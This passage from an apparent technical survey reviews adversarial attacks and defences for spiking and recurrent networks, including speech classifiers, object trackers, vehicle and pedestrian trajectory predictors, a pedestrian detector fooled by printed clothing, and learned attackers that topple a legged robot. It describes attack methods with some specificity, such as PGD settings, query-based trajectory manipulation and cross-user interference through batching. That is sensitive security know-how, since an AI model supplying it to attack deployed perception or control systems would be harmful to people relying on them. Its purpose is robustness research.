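The margin-guided search missed the utterance with a single harmful move because that utterance's margin was the 44th smallest of 84. Ranking moves by the gradient towards the strongest rival put that move 781st, so the larger budget would have covered it. But in two other utterances, the first harmful move ranked 4,509th and 5,612th. Finding all 13 this way would have taken 461,380 runs, or 73% of the full search.

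These were single rankings based on the original input, and an iterative attack with a better surrogate might succeed where they failed. Dikmen also devised the informed searches after seeing the audit's results. Still, the rare cases illustrate why a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness, even when the attacker is allowed only one tiny change.

### Two models with similar accuracy

Dikmen repeated the audit on two smaller spiking networks with the same design but different random starting weights. Both networks used 10-millisecond bins and all 700 channels of the dataset, which gave 1,297,705 neighbours for the same 100 utterances. Their validation accuracies were similar, at 72.28% and 72.53%, but single moves changed the answer 3,564 times in network A and 18,566 times in network B.

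Four utterances account for the fivefold difference. B classified them correctly, but they had many harmful neighbours and produced 15,760 of its changes. A misclassified all four and rarely changed its answer on them. On the other 96 utterances, B had fewer changes than A (2,806 against 3,195). B also stayed correct under every move on more utterances (70 against 67), so an engineer concerned with the worst single move would choose B, even though A is the better choice by total changed answers.

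These results don't generalize far beyond the audit, because the main ones come from one trained classifier and 100 inputs. The 15% share of vulnerable utterances has a margin of error of about eight points. A real disturbance in the timing of sound could move several counts or none, so moving a single count does not model sensor noise. Allowing two moves per utterance would take about 3,600 times as many runs.

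### The same weights on different software and hardware

The main audit ran the classifier on one utterance at a time on a graphics card (GPU). Software usually processes inputs in batches, and in the public SpikeSCR code, the answer for one utterance depends on the others in its batch, which should not happen. When Dikmen reversed the order of utterances within batches of 256, 531 of the 9,981 validation answers changed. Accuracy fell only from 86.33% to 85.86%, because many changes cancelled out.

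The cause was a step in the attention layers that rearranges the data incorrectly, so that values from different utterances pass through the same spiking neuron one after another. The neuron's potential then carries over from one utterance to the next. After Dikmen separated the utterances at this point, both orders gave scores that were identical to the last bit. Padding, the empty bins that bring all utterances in a batch to the same length, separately changed 344 answers.

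A guarantee for the single-utterance version therefore does not apply to the batched one, although the weights are the same. Eight of the 100 audited utterances received a different answer in a batch even with their counts unchanged. In a service that batches requests from several users, an attacker might change someone else's result without touching that person's input. The certificates above do not cover this, since they assume that inputs do not share the network's state.

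Switching processors made much less difference. Dikmen replayed all 25,820 answer-changing moves on a CPU, which agreed with the GPU on 99.90% of them. The same 13 utterances were vulnerable on both. But the replay left out the 699,250 moves that had not changed the answer on the GPU, so it does not prove that the 71 robust utterances are also robust on the CPU.

The CPU and GPU gave different answers on only 2 of 9,981 unaltered utterances. Their scores typically differed by about two millionths, but in one case by 3.05. Rounding errors that push a neuron's potential across its threshold would explain such large differences. A proof for a real device therefore has to follow the device's exact arithmetic or treat any potential within rounding error of the threshold as uncertain. Results are likely to differ more on an event-driven chip such as the Speck2b described earlier, and a proof for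 the GPU version would not cover that chip unless it accounted for the differences.

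## Tests of tracking and motion prediction

Unlike a classifier that gives one answer per recording, a tracker estimates a position in every frame and uses it to set where it searches next. In single-object tracking, a user or another program marks the target in the first frame. The tracker keeps that patch as a template and compares it with a search region around its last estimate. One bad estimate can move the search region off the target, and the tracker may then fail on later, unaltered frames.

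Suppose a tracker searches 100 pixels to either side of its last estimate, and the target moves 10 pixels to the right per frame. In one frame, an attacker drags the estimate 100 pixels to the left of the last correct one. The next search region ends where the target was two frames earlier, so the target is 20 pixels outside it. If the attacker had dragged the estimate 100 pixels to the right instead, the target would still be inside the region.

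The direction matters similarly for multi-object trackers, which run a detector on every frame and match its boxes to existing tracks. Many use a Kalman filter, a classical algorithm that predicts each object's next position from its past motion. The filter carries a state but isn't a neural network. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) reports that a single attacked frame can shift a track a long way if the push is opposite to the target's motion. It counts an attack as successful only if the target's box still matches no existing track after the attack stops.

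### Measuring the error

Overlap, or intersection over union (IoU), compares the predicted box with the true one:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area inside both boxes}}{\text{area inside at least one box}}$$

Two equal squares offset by half their width have an overlap of one third. The success score is the average overlap across frames, calculated as the area under the curve of the share of frames above each overlap threshold. Precision is the share of frames in which the centre error, the distance between the centres of the two boxes, is below a fixed limit. Neither score shows whether the tracker recovers after losing the target, because a tracker that loses it for good halfway through a video can score the same as one that loses it in every second frame.

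Motion predictors forecast a path instead of a box. For predicted positions $\hat p_t$ and true positions $p_t$ over the next $T$ steps, the average and final displacement errors are

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \|\hat p_t - p_t\|_2, \qquad \text{FDE} = \|\hat p_T - p_T\|_2$$

### An attack on a tracker with two cameras

In *Adversarial Attack for RGB-Event based Visual Object Tracking*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked CEUTrack, a tracker that combines colour images with event-camera data. CEUTrack uses a vision transformer, so it is neither recurrent nor spiking.

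The attack runs ten PGD steps per frame and changes each pixel by at most ten brightness levels. Its loss pulls the predicted box towards a place the attacker chooses, and away from both the true box and the tracker's original prediction. The attack alters events differently depending on their format. Event voxels are small blocks of space and time, and the tracker fills unused voxel slots with zeros. The attack puts new voxels into those slots and uses the gradient to shift their position and time. For event frames, which are images made by adding up events, it changes the pixel values directly.

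For each new frame, the search starts from the perturbation found for the previous one. The attack therefore needs no future frames, but it needs the weights and the true box, and it must compute ten gradients before the next frame arrives.

The table shows the tracker's precision before and after the attack on three datasets.

| Dataset | Images and voxels, before | After | Images and event frames, before | After |
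|---|---|---|---|---|
| COESOT | 75.8% | 5.1% | 74.5% | 4.2% |
| FE108 | 68.8% | 0.2% | 90.3% | 9.8% |
| VisEvent | 69.5% | 3.5% | 65.3% | 8.2% |

Attacks on the colour images did most of the damage. On COESOT, attacking only the images reduced the voxel version's precision to 5.0%, while attacking only the voxels left it at 75.0%. The tracker probably made little use of the voxels, so this doesn't show that they are robust. With voxels as its only input, its precision was just 12.6% before any attack, and the retiming method of Lee and Myung, adapted to this tracker, lowered that to 9.2%. Event frames carried more information, and attacking only the frames reduced precision from 74.5% to 21.6%.

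The method is more relevant to recurrent and spiking trackers than the numbers are. Any tracker that searches near its last estimate can lose its target in the way described above. A recurrent tracker could also carry the disturbance forward in its hidden state. An attack on a spiking tracker would need a well-chosen surrogate gradient. Chen and colleagues attacked every frame, so their results do not show how long the tracker would stay lost after the attack ended.

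### Misleading predictions of where cars will go

More evidence on recurrent networks comes from motion prediction. A self-driving car forecasts the paths of nearby vehicles from their recent positions, so an attacker can influence the forecast by driving in a particular way, without access to the car's electronics.

*On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) tested three predictors: FQA, which uses an LSTM; GRIP++, which uses a GRU; and Trajectron++, which uses both. The PGD attack could move each past position by up to one metre, but had to keep speed, acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration within three standard deviations of the dataset's average. On average, the attack increased the mean error over the predicted path (ADE) by 167% and the error at its final point (FDE) by 150%. In 62.2% of attacks, the average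 deviation in the attacker's chosen direction exceeded 1.85 metres, half a lane's width.

Misleading a single forecast is easier than misleading a series of them, because the same path has to mislead every forecast in the series. On the Apolloscape dataset, attacks on a single forecast increased the average displacement error by 239%, compared with 142% when the attacker had to mislead every forecast made over three seconds. The share of deviations above 1.85 metres fell from 53.6% to 22%.

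Some of these paths were impossible to drive. *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) points out that the recorded data contain accelerations above 20 m/s², about twice what a top sports car can manage, so limits based on those data are too loose. Under realistic limits, the earlier attack raised the ADE of Trajectron++ with a map from 1.88 to only 1.93 metres. The AdvDO attack adjusts acceleration and steering instead of positions, so it searches among paths that a car can follow. It raised the ADE to 3.20 metres within realistic limits, so the earlier attack's weak result came from its search method, not from any robustness of the predictor.

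They also attacked AgentFormer, a transformer, on the same data:

| Predictor | ADE before | ADE after | FDE before | FDE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, with map | 1.88 m | 3.20 m | 4.10 m | 8.56 m |
| Trajectron++, no map | 2.10 m | 3.58 m | 5.00 m | 9.36 m |
| AgentFormer, with map | 1.83 m | 3.39 m | 3.81 m | 5.75 m |
| AgentFormer, no map | 2.20 m | 3.81 m | 4.82 m | 6.01 m |

ADE rose by 70% to 85% in all four cases. FDE roughly doubled for the recurrent predictor but rose by 25% to 51% for the transformer, AgentFormer. This difference in FDE is evidence against Cao and colleagues' suggestion that AgentFormer's design may make it more vulnerable. The two networks differ in too many respects to attribute the gap to recurrence.

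An attacker may not need gradients. *DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a path that already causes the wrong forecast and moves it step by step towards the original path, checking each time that the forecast is still wrong. With 1,000 queries per scene, it made cars appear to turn, speed up or slow down in 76% to 81% of cases for GRIP++ and for Trajectron++ without a map, and in 41% for Trajectron++ with a map. The map probably helps because the attacker cannot change it. Each check compares the forecast with the car's true future path, so the attacker has to know that path and see the predictor's output, which is feasible on a test bench with recorded traffic but hardly on a road.

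### Pedestrians

Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues (2021), in *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?*, altered one pedestrian's past positions until the network predicted that this person would collide with someone else. They counted a collision when the two predicted paths came within 20 centimetres of each other. For Social-LSTM, changes averaging 3.1 centimetres per position raised the share of scenes with a predicted collision from 7.8% to 89.8%. Current methods for locating people make average errors of more than 20 centimetres, so a real system might not notice such small changes. These errors might also distort the changes before they reached the network, which the tests did not take into account.

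The perturbations also transferred between networks. Those computed on Social-LSTM made another network, D-Pool, predict collisions in 88.4% of scenes. They made a hand-written model with an explicit rule against collisions do so in only 0.69% of scenes, although that model is less accurate overall.

### Effects on a planner

A wrong forecast is dangerous only if the car acts on it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe a case in which the attacker drives alongside the victim and deviates by at most half a metre over three seconds. The average leftward error of the prediction model GRIP++ rises from 0.18 to 1.27 metres, so the attacker appears to be changing lanes. The victim's planner then brakes at 12 m/s², which exceeds the driving software's limit for normal driving. The researchers reproduced the attack in a simulator on Baidu Apollo, a real self-driving system.

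Cao and colleagues counted crashes over 150 simulated scenes. When the car made one six-second plan and followed it, the attack led to collisions in 26 scenes with a rule-based planner and in 10 with a planner that optimises the car's path. When the car replanned every half second, the counts fell to 12 and 7. The other vehicles replayed recorded movements and could not brake in response to the car, so the simulation may overstate collisions from behind. Cao and colleagues do not name the predictor used in this test in the main text, so the crashes are not clear evidence about recurrent networks.

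### Smoothing as a defence

Attacked paths often contain frequent changes in acceleration, so smoothing the observed path is an obvious defence. On D-Pool, smoothing reduced the rate of predicted collisions under attack from 88.0% to 61.6%, but the rate rose to 72.0% when Saadatnejad and colleagues included the smoothing in the attack's search. Fine-tuning D-Pool on attacked paths helped more, cutting the rate from 37.3% to 14.7% against changes of up to 3 centimetres. ADE without an attack rose only from 0.57 to 0.60 metres.

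Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, averaged 20 predictions from noisy copies of the input. They first found that the effect of an attack depends heavily on the traffic situation. When attacks were limited to 0.25 metres, the average displacement error of Trajectron++ rose from 0.473 to 0.663 metres for left turns at a junction, but from 0.116 to 4.989 metres at roundabouts.

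At roundabouts, the best version of the defence reduced the error under attack to 0.487 metres. It added noise to the vehicle's control inputs, such as acceleration, during both training and use. Without an attack, its error was 0.376 metres, about three times that of the original predictor. Applying stronger noise of this type to a network trained without it raised the error under attack to 10.6 metres. Schumann and colleagues do not say whether the attacker computed gradients through the averaged predictor or only through the original one. If only through the original, the improvement may shrink under an attack adapted to the defence, as it did for D-Pool.

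### Clothing that hides people from a recurrent detector

Many trackers depend on a detector to find their targets. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Event-Based Pedestrian Detectors*, attacked RVT-B, a recurrent vision transformer that detects pedestrians and vehicles in event-camera data. This appears to be the only published adversarial test of a recurrent event-camera detector. Unlike the event-stream attacks described earlier, the attack was also tested physically, with a printed pattern in front of a real event camera.

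They designed black and white clothing by rendering a video of a walking human figure, converting it into events and using the detector's gradient to adjust the pattern. In simulation, at a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detector missed the pedestrian in 63.1% of short event sequences with the designed pattern and 4.7% with a random one. A pattern on the legs alone hid the pedestrian in 21.9% of sequences, compared with 4.7% for a pattern on the upper body, perhaps because moving legs produce more events.

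They then printed the pattern on paper, cut the paper into clothes and recorded people wearing them. Indoors, the detector missed the wearer in 74.3% of sequences, compared with 4.3% and 0% for two sets of ordinary clothes. Outdoors, it missed the wearer in 46.0% of sequences, but there was no outdoor comparison with ordinary clothes.

The result depends strongly on how confident the detector must be before it reports a person. When this threshold was lowered from 0.25 to 0.01, the detector missed only 2.1% of indoor sequences, although a threshold that low would normally cause many false alarms. The detector also had low average precision, a score that combines missed people and false alarms, even without the attack. It scored only 14.5% to 18.0% for ordinary clothes indoors at the higher threshold. The tests did not examine whether the detector's recurrent state made the attack easier or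 harder.

### Spiking trackers

No adversarial test of a spiking tracker appears to have been published. Spiking trackers include SDTrack, which uses only event data, and SpikeFET, which combines events with ordinary frames. *Fully Spiking Neural Networks for Unified Frame-Event Object Tracking* (2025) shows SpikeFET tracking in low light and overexposed scenes, and describes a module that makes it less sensitive to changes in the target's position. *Spike-TBR* (2025) tests a related component, a layer of spiking neurons that cleans up event data before another network processes them. It reports resilience to noise even after training on clean data.

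These conditions are common in practice and worth testing, but they are not worst cases, because darkness and sensor noise do not adapt to the network. The layer in *Spike-TBR* removes noise because isolated events fade from the membrane potential before it reaches the threshold. The leaky neuron from the earlier examples, for instance, fires after three events in a row. If noise causes an event in 1% of time steps, the chance that any given three steps all contain one is one in a million, but an attacker who can add events can make the neuron fire by adding three in a row. Randomly missing events are also a mild test because they thin out the whole target evenly, while an attacker could delete the few events that separate it from the background.

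Attacks can disrupt pedestrian predictors far more than random noise does. Random noise averaging 19.9 centimetres per position raised the D-Pool predictor's rate of predicted collisions from 7.3% to 17.6%. The attack raised it to 88.0% with changes about a fifth as large.

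## Tests of controllers in closed loop

A controller's command changes its next input, unlike a classifier's answer. Small errors in individual commands can therefore build up, even when the network passes every robustness test on single inputs.

### Why robustness on each frame is not enough

Suppose a machine is at distance $x_t$ from its target position. The controller reads this distance with an error $\delta_t$ of at most $\varepsilon$, which an attacker chooses, and moves the machine back by $k$ times the reading:

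$$x_{t+1} = x_t - k(x_t + \delta_t) = (1-k)\,x_t - k\,\delta_t, \qquad 0 < k < 2$$

In a single step the attacker can change the command by at most $k\varepsilon$. Over many steps the effects add up, and the largest error the attacker can cause approaches

$$k\varepsilon\,\big(1 + |1-k| + |1-k|^2 + \dots\big) = \frac{k\,\varepsilon}{1 - |1-k|}$$

| $k$ | Largest change to one command | Worst position error |
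|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $0.2\,\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ |
| 1 | $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ |
| 1.8 | $1.8\,\varepsilon$ | $9\,\varepsilon$ |

With $k = 1.8$ the controller overshoots, and an attacker who flips the sign of the reading error at every step makes each overshoot larger than the last: $1.8\varepsilon$, $3.24\varepsilon$, $4.39\varepsilon$, approaching $9\varepsilon$. A constant reading error eventually leaves the machine only $\varepsilon$ off target. Random errors spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ typically leave it about $1.7\varepsilon$ off, so a test with random noise would greatly underestimate how far an attacker can push the machine off target.

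The result also depends on the machine. A controller with $k = 0.9$ has a worst error of $\varepsilon$. On a machine that moves twice as far for the same command, the same controller acts like one with $k = 1.8$, and its worst error is $9\varepsilon$. Tests and certificates that cover only the network cannot distinguish these two cases.

### The attacker's decision problem

Many controllers come from reinforcement learning, which trains a policy (here, a network that chooses actions) by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, define an attack on what such a policy sees. When the machine is in state $s$, the attacker shows the policy a false state $\hat s$ from an allowed set $B(s)$. The machine itself stays in $s$ and moves on from there. Against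 a fixed policy $\pi$ without memory, the lowest expected future reward $V$ that an attacker can force satisfies

$$V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

where $p$ is the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$, $R$ is the reward, and the discount factor $\gamma < 1$ gives later rewards less weight. The attacker picks the false state with the worst consequences, counting all later attacks as well. Starting from any guess for $V$ and applying the right-hand side repeatedly leads to the solution. An attack that maximises the error of each command separately is weaker, because it can't accept a harmless-looking command now to set up a crash later.

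Defending is harder than attacking in this framework. Zhang, Chen and colleagues give a three-state example in which an attacker reduces the normally optimal policy's reward to zero, while a random policy still receives some reward because its actions don't depend on its observations. They also prove that there may be no memoryless policy that is best in every state under attack.

Another of their theorems bounds the loss of reward by a constant times the largest change an attack can cause in the policy's action probabilities. The constant is $2\,[1 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)^2]$ times the largest reward. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a common choice, this is about 19,800 times the largest reward, but the loss can never exceed 200 times the largest reward. The bound is therefore informative only if no attack changes the action probabilities by more than about 1%. They used the bound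 to motivate a training penalty on changes in the policy's actions under small changes in its observations.

### LSTM policies under a learned attacker

In a follow-up, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained the attacker by reinforcement learning too. Its reward was the negative of the victim's. The victim's policy is part of the attacker's environment, so training the attacker takes many runs but doesn't require the policy's gradients or weights.

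One study tested a learned attacker on four simulated bodies that earn reward for moving forward. The limit on changes to each observed value ranged from 0.05 to 0.15, depending on the task. On Ant, a four-legged body, the average return fell from 5,687 to 5,261 under random noise, to 268 under the strongest earlier attack, and to −872 under the learned attacker, which made the body walk backwards.

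As a defence, they alternated between training the policy and training the attacker, each against the current version of the other. The table gives the average return without an attack and under the strongest of six kinds of attack, which together included hundreds of attackers. For each entry, they trained 21 policies and reported the one with median robustness.

| Policy and training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
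|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory, ordinary | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
| LSTM, ordinary | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,696 / −513 | 5,609 / −886 |
| No memory, penalty | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
| No memory, learned attacker | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,417 / 2,170 |
| LSTM, learned attacker | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
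| LSTM, learned attacker and penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

An LSTM alone gave little protection, and on HalfCheetah it did worse than the policy without memory. When both kinds of policy were trained against the learned attacker, the LSTM did better on all four tasks, although the difference on HalfCheetah could be due to chance, given that only 50 episodes were tested. Adding the penalty helped most on Ant, which has by far the most observed values (111).

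As with any attack, these returns are upper bounds on the worst-case return. The LSTM results need extra caution because the proof that solving an ordinary learning problem yields the best attacker assumes a policy without memory. An LSTM's next action also depends on its hidden state, so the best attacker would have to know or infer that state.

### How memory helps and harms

Zhang, Chen and colleagues illustrate the benefit of memory with an agent that has to reach a goal on a grid while avoiding traps. An attacker who shifts the observed position by one cell makes the agent run into a trap repeatedly. The agent uses a lookup table instead of a neural network, so this weakness can't come from a badly trained network. A policy with eight memory states almost eliminates the effect of the attack. Memory helps because the agent can compare what it sees now with where its earlier moves should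 have taken it.

The simplest kind of memory is a running average. In the earlier example with $k = 1$, let the controller act on an average $h_t$ instead of the latest reading:

$$h_t = 0.9\,h_{t-1} + 0.1\,(x_t + \delta_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t - h_t$$

| Reading errors | Position error without memory | Position error with the average |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong reading of size $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$, for one step | At most $0.26\,\varepsilon$, but it swings back and forth for dozens of steps |
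| Independent random errors | As large as the reading errors | 28% smaller |
| Worst attack | $\varepsilon$ | About $4\,\varepsilon$ |

The average reduces random noise, but it also delays the controller's reaction, so the machine overshoots. An attacker who flips the sign of the error about every ten steps keeps adding to this overshoot. An LSTM can learn to do better than a fixed average because its gates can give a suspicious reading less weight. But the gates also receive the attacked input, which may explain why the LSTMs in the table needed training against an attacker before memory helped much.

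### Toppling a four-legged robot

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked a recurrent controller on a real machine. Their main target was a walking policy, built with gated recurrent units, for the four-legged robot ANYmal. Team CERBERUS had used this policy in a mission in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US government competition in tunnels and caves, and the policy rarely failed in the real world.

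The attacker is a separate network that reads the same observations as the walking policy and acts 50 times per second. It can interfere in three ways:

| What the attacker changes | Range |
|---|---|
| Commanded walking speed, forwards and sideways | ±0.5 m/s |
| Commanded turning speed | ±0.5 rad/s |
| Error in the estimated roll, pitch and yaw | ±3° |
| Force on each foot | ±15 N |

#### Keeping the attack realistic

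Shi and colleagues chose the ranges from experience with robots in the field. On flat indoor ground, the robot's orientation estimate was already off by almost 3° at times. No attacked value could change by more than a tenth of its maximum per step, so an orientation error needed at least 0.2 seconds to grow from zero to 3°.

Without further limits, the learned attacker jumped between the extremes, which real estimation errors rarely do. Shi and colleagues therefore penalised large weights in the attacker's network, which limits how sharply its output can respond to its input. The attacker maximises

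$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(-1_{\text{alive}} + r_t\big)\Big] - \lambda \prod_i \|W_i\|_\infty$$

where $1_{\text{alive}}$ is 1 as long as the robot has not failed, $W_i$ holds the weights of the attacker's layer $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The extra reward $r_t$ gives the attacker credit for tilting the body, shaking it and pushing the joint motors beyond their torque limits. It guides the attacker before it has caused its first fall.

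The obvious alternative of rewarding the attacker for the reward the walking policy loses did not work. A fall reduced the policy's reward less than a long stretch of bad walking did, so the attacker learned to make the robot walk badly without falling. Evaluations that measure only lost reward may miss falls for the same reason.

#### Which attacks succeeded

Within these ranges, no single one of the three kinds of interference could topple the robot, but any two together could. In simulation, the attacker also learned to use the terrain. Near stairs, it turned the robot towards the edge before making it fall.

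The physical test used false commands and orientation errors because the researchers could not reproduce the foot forces precisely. With orientation errors of up to 3°, the attack made the robot lose its balance in simulation and in reality, where an early stop prevented damage. When the researchers scaled the same attack down to 2°, the robot stayed upright in both. This doesn't establish that 2° is safe, because they did not train a new attacker for that limit.

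Shi and colleagues conclude that the risk of such failures in normal operation is "non-negligible". The robot's ordinary estimation errors are large enough to cause one, but only if they follow a harmful pattern and coincide with harmful commands. An attacker could arrange both, but would need live access to the robot's sensor data and to its command and estimation channels.

In simulation, the learned attacker also toppled a robot controlled by a simpler policy, a network that has no memory and doesn't see the terrain. It succeeded every time with pushes of at most 100 newtons along each axis. Four standard tests with constant, changing or sudden pushes in the same range caused no falls in 1,000 trials, so random tests would have missed this weakness. Shi and colleagues also gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the robot with joysticks. Only three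 succeeded, and the best of them took 4.0 seconds on average, compared with 1.38 seconds for the learned attacker.

The attacks do not depend on recurrence, since the same method also worked in simulation against a classical controller that plans its steps with a model of the robot. The study did not compare the recurrent policy with a version without memory, so it does not show whether the recurrent units made the robot easier or harder to topple.

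#### Retraining

The researchers then trained the recurrent policy further, with a 5% chance that the learned attacker replaced the random disturbances. New attackers could not make the robot fall under the retrained policy, in simulation or in reality, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. The robot also kept its balance on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where it had quickly lost it under the original policy. The average error in following speed commands changed by less than 0.01 m/s on every terrain.

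That is a much better trade-off than adversarial training gave on images, but the evidence for it is that a search for successful attacks failed. Shi and colleagues show with the simpler policy that such a search can miss weaknesses. They trained the policy against an attacker that could push it in only one sideways direction, and a new attacker then toppled it by pushing in the opposite direction. Each attacker also tends to settle on one strategy, so several attackers with different rewards are a better test than one. None of the attackers altered the recurrent policy's 208 height measurements of the surrounding ground, which Shi and colleagues name as a likely further weakness.

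### Proofs for the whole loop

A proof for the network alone bounds its commands for a given range of inputs. A proof for the whole loop also has to show that those commands keep the inputs within that range. In the example above, replace the fixed gain with a network whose command differs from 1.8 times the reading by at most $0.1\varepsilon$, for all readings up to $10.5\varepsilon$. If the position error is at most $9.5\varepsilon$, the reading is at most $10.5\varepsilon$, and the next position error is at most

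$$0.8 \times 9.5\,\varepsilon + 1.8\,\varepsilon + 0.1\,\varepsilon = 9.5\,\varepsilon$$

The machine therefore cannot leave this range, however long the attack lasts. The range is an invariant set like those described earlier, but it contains the machine's state rather than a recurrent network's.

*Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (Wang, Weng and Daniel, 2019) automated this argument. Its algorithm splits the policy into a linear part and a remainder, uses an existing verifier to bound the remainder, and calculates how far the machine could move. If the resulting readings exceed the assumed range, the algorithm enlarges the range and repeats the calculation. The method can also allow for errors in the model of the machine.

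One study applied a new certification method to a small network that balances a pole on a moving cart, while an attacker falsified the measured angle of the pole. The traditional method, which bounds only how strongly the network can amplify its input, certified errors of up to 0.014°. The new method certified errors about 5.3 times as large, or roughly 0.07°, when the pole was allowed to lean by up to 0.7°.

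Their attack on the same system exploits the loop's resonance, much as flipping the sign did in the first example. With measurement errors of up to 0.07°, the pole never moved more than 0.073° in a million steps of random simulation, but the attack moved it 0.44° within 2,500 steps, or 50 seconds. The simulation therefore underestimated the worst case by a factor of at least six.

The proof method doesn't require a continuous policy, and it worked when Wang, Weng and Daniel rounded the commands to a few discrete levels. That is encouraging for spiking controllers, whose outputs also jump. However, the method covers only policies that have no memory or use a fixed number of past readings. For an LSTM or a spiking network with a lasting membrane potential, the invariant set would have to include the network's internal state as well.

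The gain of a recurrent controller is the largest factor by which it can amplify a signal. If the controller's gain times the machine's gain is below 1, disturbances are guaranteed to die out as they go round the loop. The recurrent equilibrium networks described earlier let an engineer set an upper bound on the controller's gain in advance. With a bound of 2, the machine's gain would have to be below 0.5. Many machines don't meet this condition without modification. A drone's position, for instance, is the sum of all its past movements, so its gain over unlimited time is infinite, and the engineer would first have to stabilise the drone with a simpler controller.

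*Lyapunov Neural ODE State-Feedback Control Policies* (2024) builds stability into training instead. The policy learns to make a measure $V$ of the distance from the target fall at a rate of at least $\kappa V$. If an attacker can change the state by at most $\bar\epsilon$, then

$$\frac{dV}{dt} \le -\kappa V + L\,\bar\epsilon$$

where $L$ describes how sharply $V$ and the system respond to changes. Whenever $V$ exceeds $L\bar\epsilon/\kappa$ it must fall, so the machine ends up within a known distance of its target. This policy computes its command from the machine's current state, so the result does not cover controllers with memory either. None of these proofs would apply to the quadruped's recurrent policy without substantial further work.

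### Spiking controllers in flight

The spiking controller on the palm-sized Crazyflie shows that such networks can stabilise a real quadcopter, but not how they behave under attack. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* describes a related neuron design in which inputs also shift the firing threshold. This lets the network accumulate error over time and correct a lasting offset, as classical controllers do. An attacker who slightly falsifies a sensor reading for a long time could make the network accumulate a false error, though the survey describes no test of this.

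The 26-gram flapping-wing robot mentioned at the start uses one spiking network to estimate its orientation and another to control it. In free flight, its average tracking errors were 6.3° in pitch and 8.9° in heading. The out-of-distribution tests in *Spiking Neural Network Control of a Flapping-Wing Robot on Resource-Constrained Hardware* varied only the flapping frequency, from 2 to 4 beats per second, compared with 3.25 in training. A version that only adjusted a built-in rhythm was more robust than one that sent commands directly to the wings, which became irregular at the unfamiliar frequencies. The paper leaves gusts and outdoor flight for later work.

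The robot's heading estimate is a likely target. The network estimates how fast the robot turns, and the software adds up these estimates to get the heading, without an independent check. A constant error of 0.5° per second in the turning rate would put the heading off by 30° after a minute. The training flights lasted only 2 to 14 seconds each, too short for an error of that size to build up.

van Breukelen Castillo (2025), in *Spiking Neural Networks for High-Speed Continuous Quadcopter Control Using Proximal Policy Optimization*, compared a spiking and an ordinary network on a racing drone that flies through gates. In 1,000 simulated flights from random starting positions, the spiking policy crashed in 44.8% and the ordinary one in 67.3%. In three real flights of 12 seconds each, the spiking policy passed 46.3 gates on average and the ordinary one 40.7, although the spiking network managed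 only about 357 updates per second against 895.

Each policy came from a single training run, and results in reinforcement learning vary so much between runs that chance, rather than the use of spikes, could explain the difference in robustness. The spiking network also processed each observation separately, over ten internal cycles, and carried no information from one observation to the next, so the comparison does not test the effect of memory.

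Other work varies the network instead of its input. *Efficient and robust control with spikes that constrain free energy* (2026) describes a spiking controller for a swarm of drones and reports that random changes of up to 10% in the connection weights had a negligible effect, because many neurons share each task. This tolerance is useful on imperfect chips, but it offers no protection against a false reading that reaches all of those neurons at once.

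*Adaptive Surrogate Gradients for Sequential Reinforcement Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) presents a controller for the Crazyflie that turns position, speed and orientation into motor commands 100 times per second. Converting policies to spiking networks improved their robustness in the video game Breakout, according to the title of a 2019 paper cited in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Spiking Q-learning* (2022). This claim calls for caution because, as noted earlier, converted image classifiers can look safer than they are.

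Nobody appears to have published a test in which an optimising attacker tries to crash a spiking controller. The usual obstacle, the lack of a useful gradient, would not prevent one. The learned attackers of Zhang, Chen and colleagues and of Shi and colleagues only need to run the controller many times in simulation, so they don't depend on the choice of surrogate gradient. Several of these flight projects already have a simulator that could be used.

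### Liquid networks

A liquid network is a recurrent network whose state follows a differential equation and changes at a speed that depends on the input. Closed-form versions replace this equation with a formula that is faster to compute. Small liquid networks have done well in real flight, and their developers describe them as robust, mostly meaning that they cope with unfamiliar surroundings.

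In *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks*, Chahine, Hasani and colleagues (2023) trained several networks to fly a camera drone towards a target in a forest, then tested them in that forest and in new places. Each network flew 40 times in each place.

| Network | Training forest | Other forest spot | Lawn | Patio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 82.5% | 92.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
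| Liquid, differential equation | 100% | 95% | 57.5% | 52.5% |
| Liquid, closed form | 85% | 95% | 90% | 67.5% |

The closed-form network's advantage on the lawn and patio is too large to be due to chance. The other liquid network did slightly worse than the LSTM on the lawn, so not all liquid designs share the benefit. What Chahine and colleagues call adversaries in the patio test were other chairs placed near the target chair, and nobody optimised their appearance or position to mislead the network.

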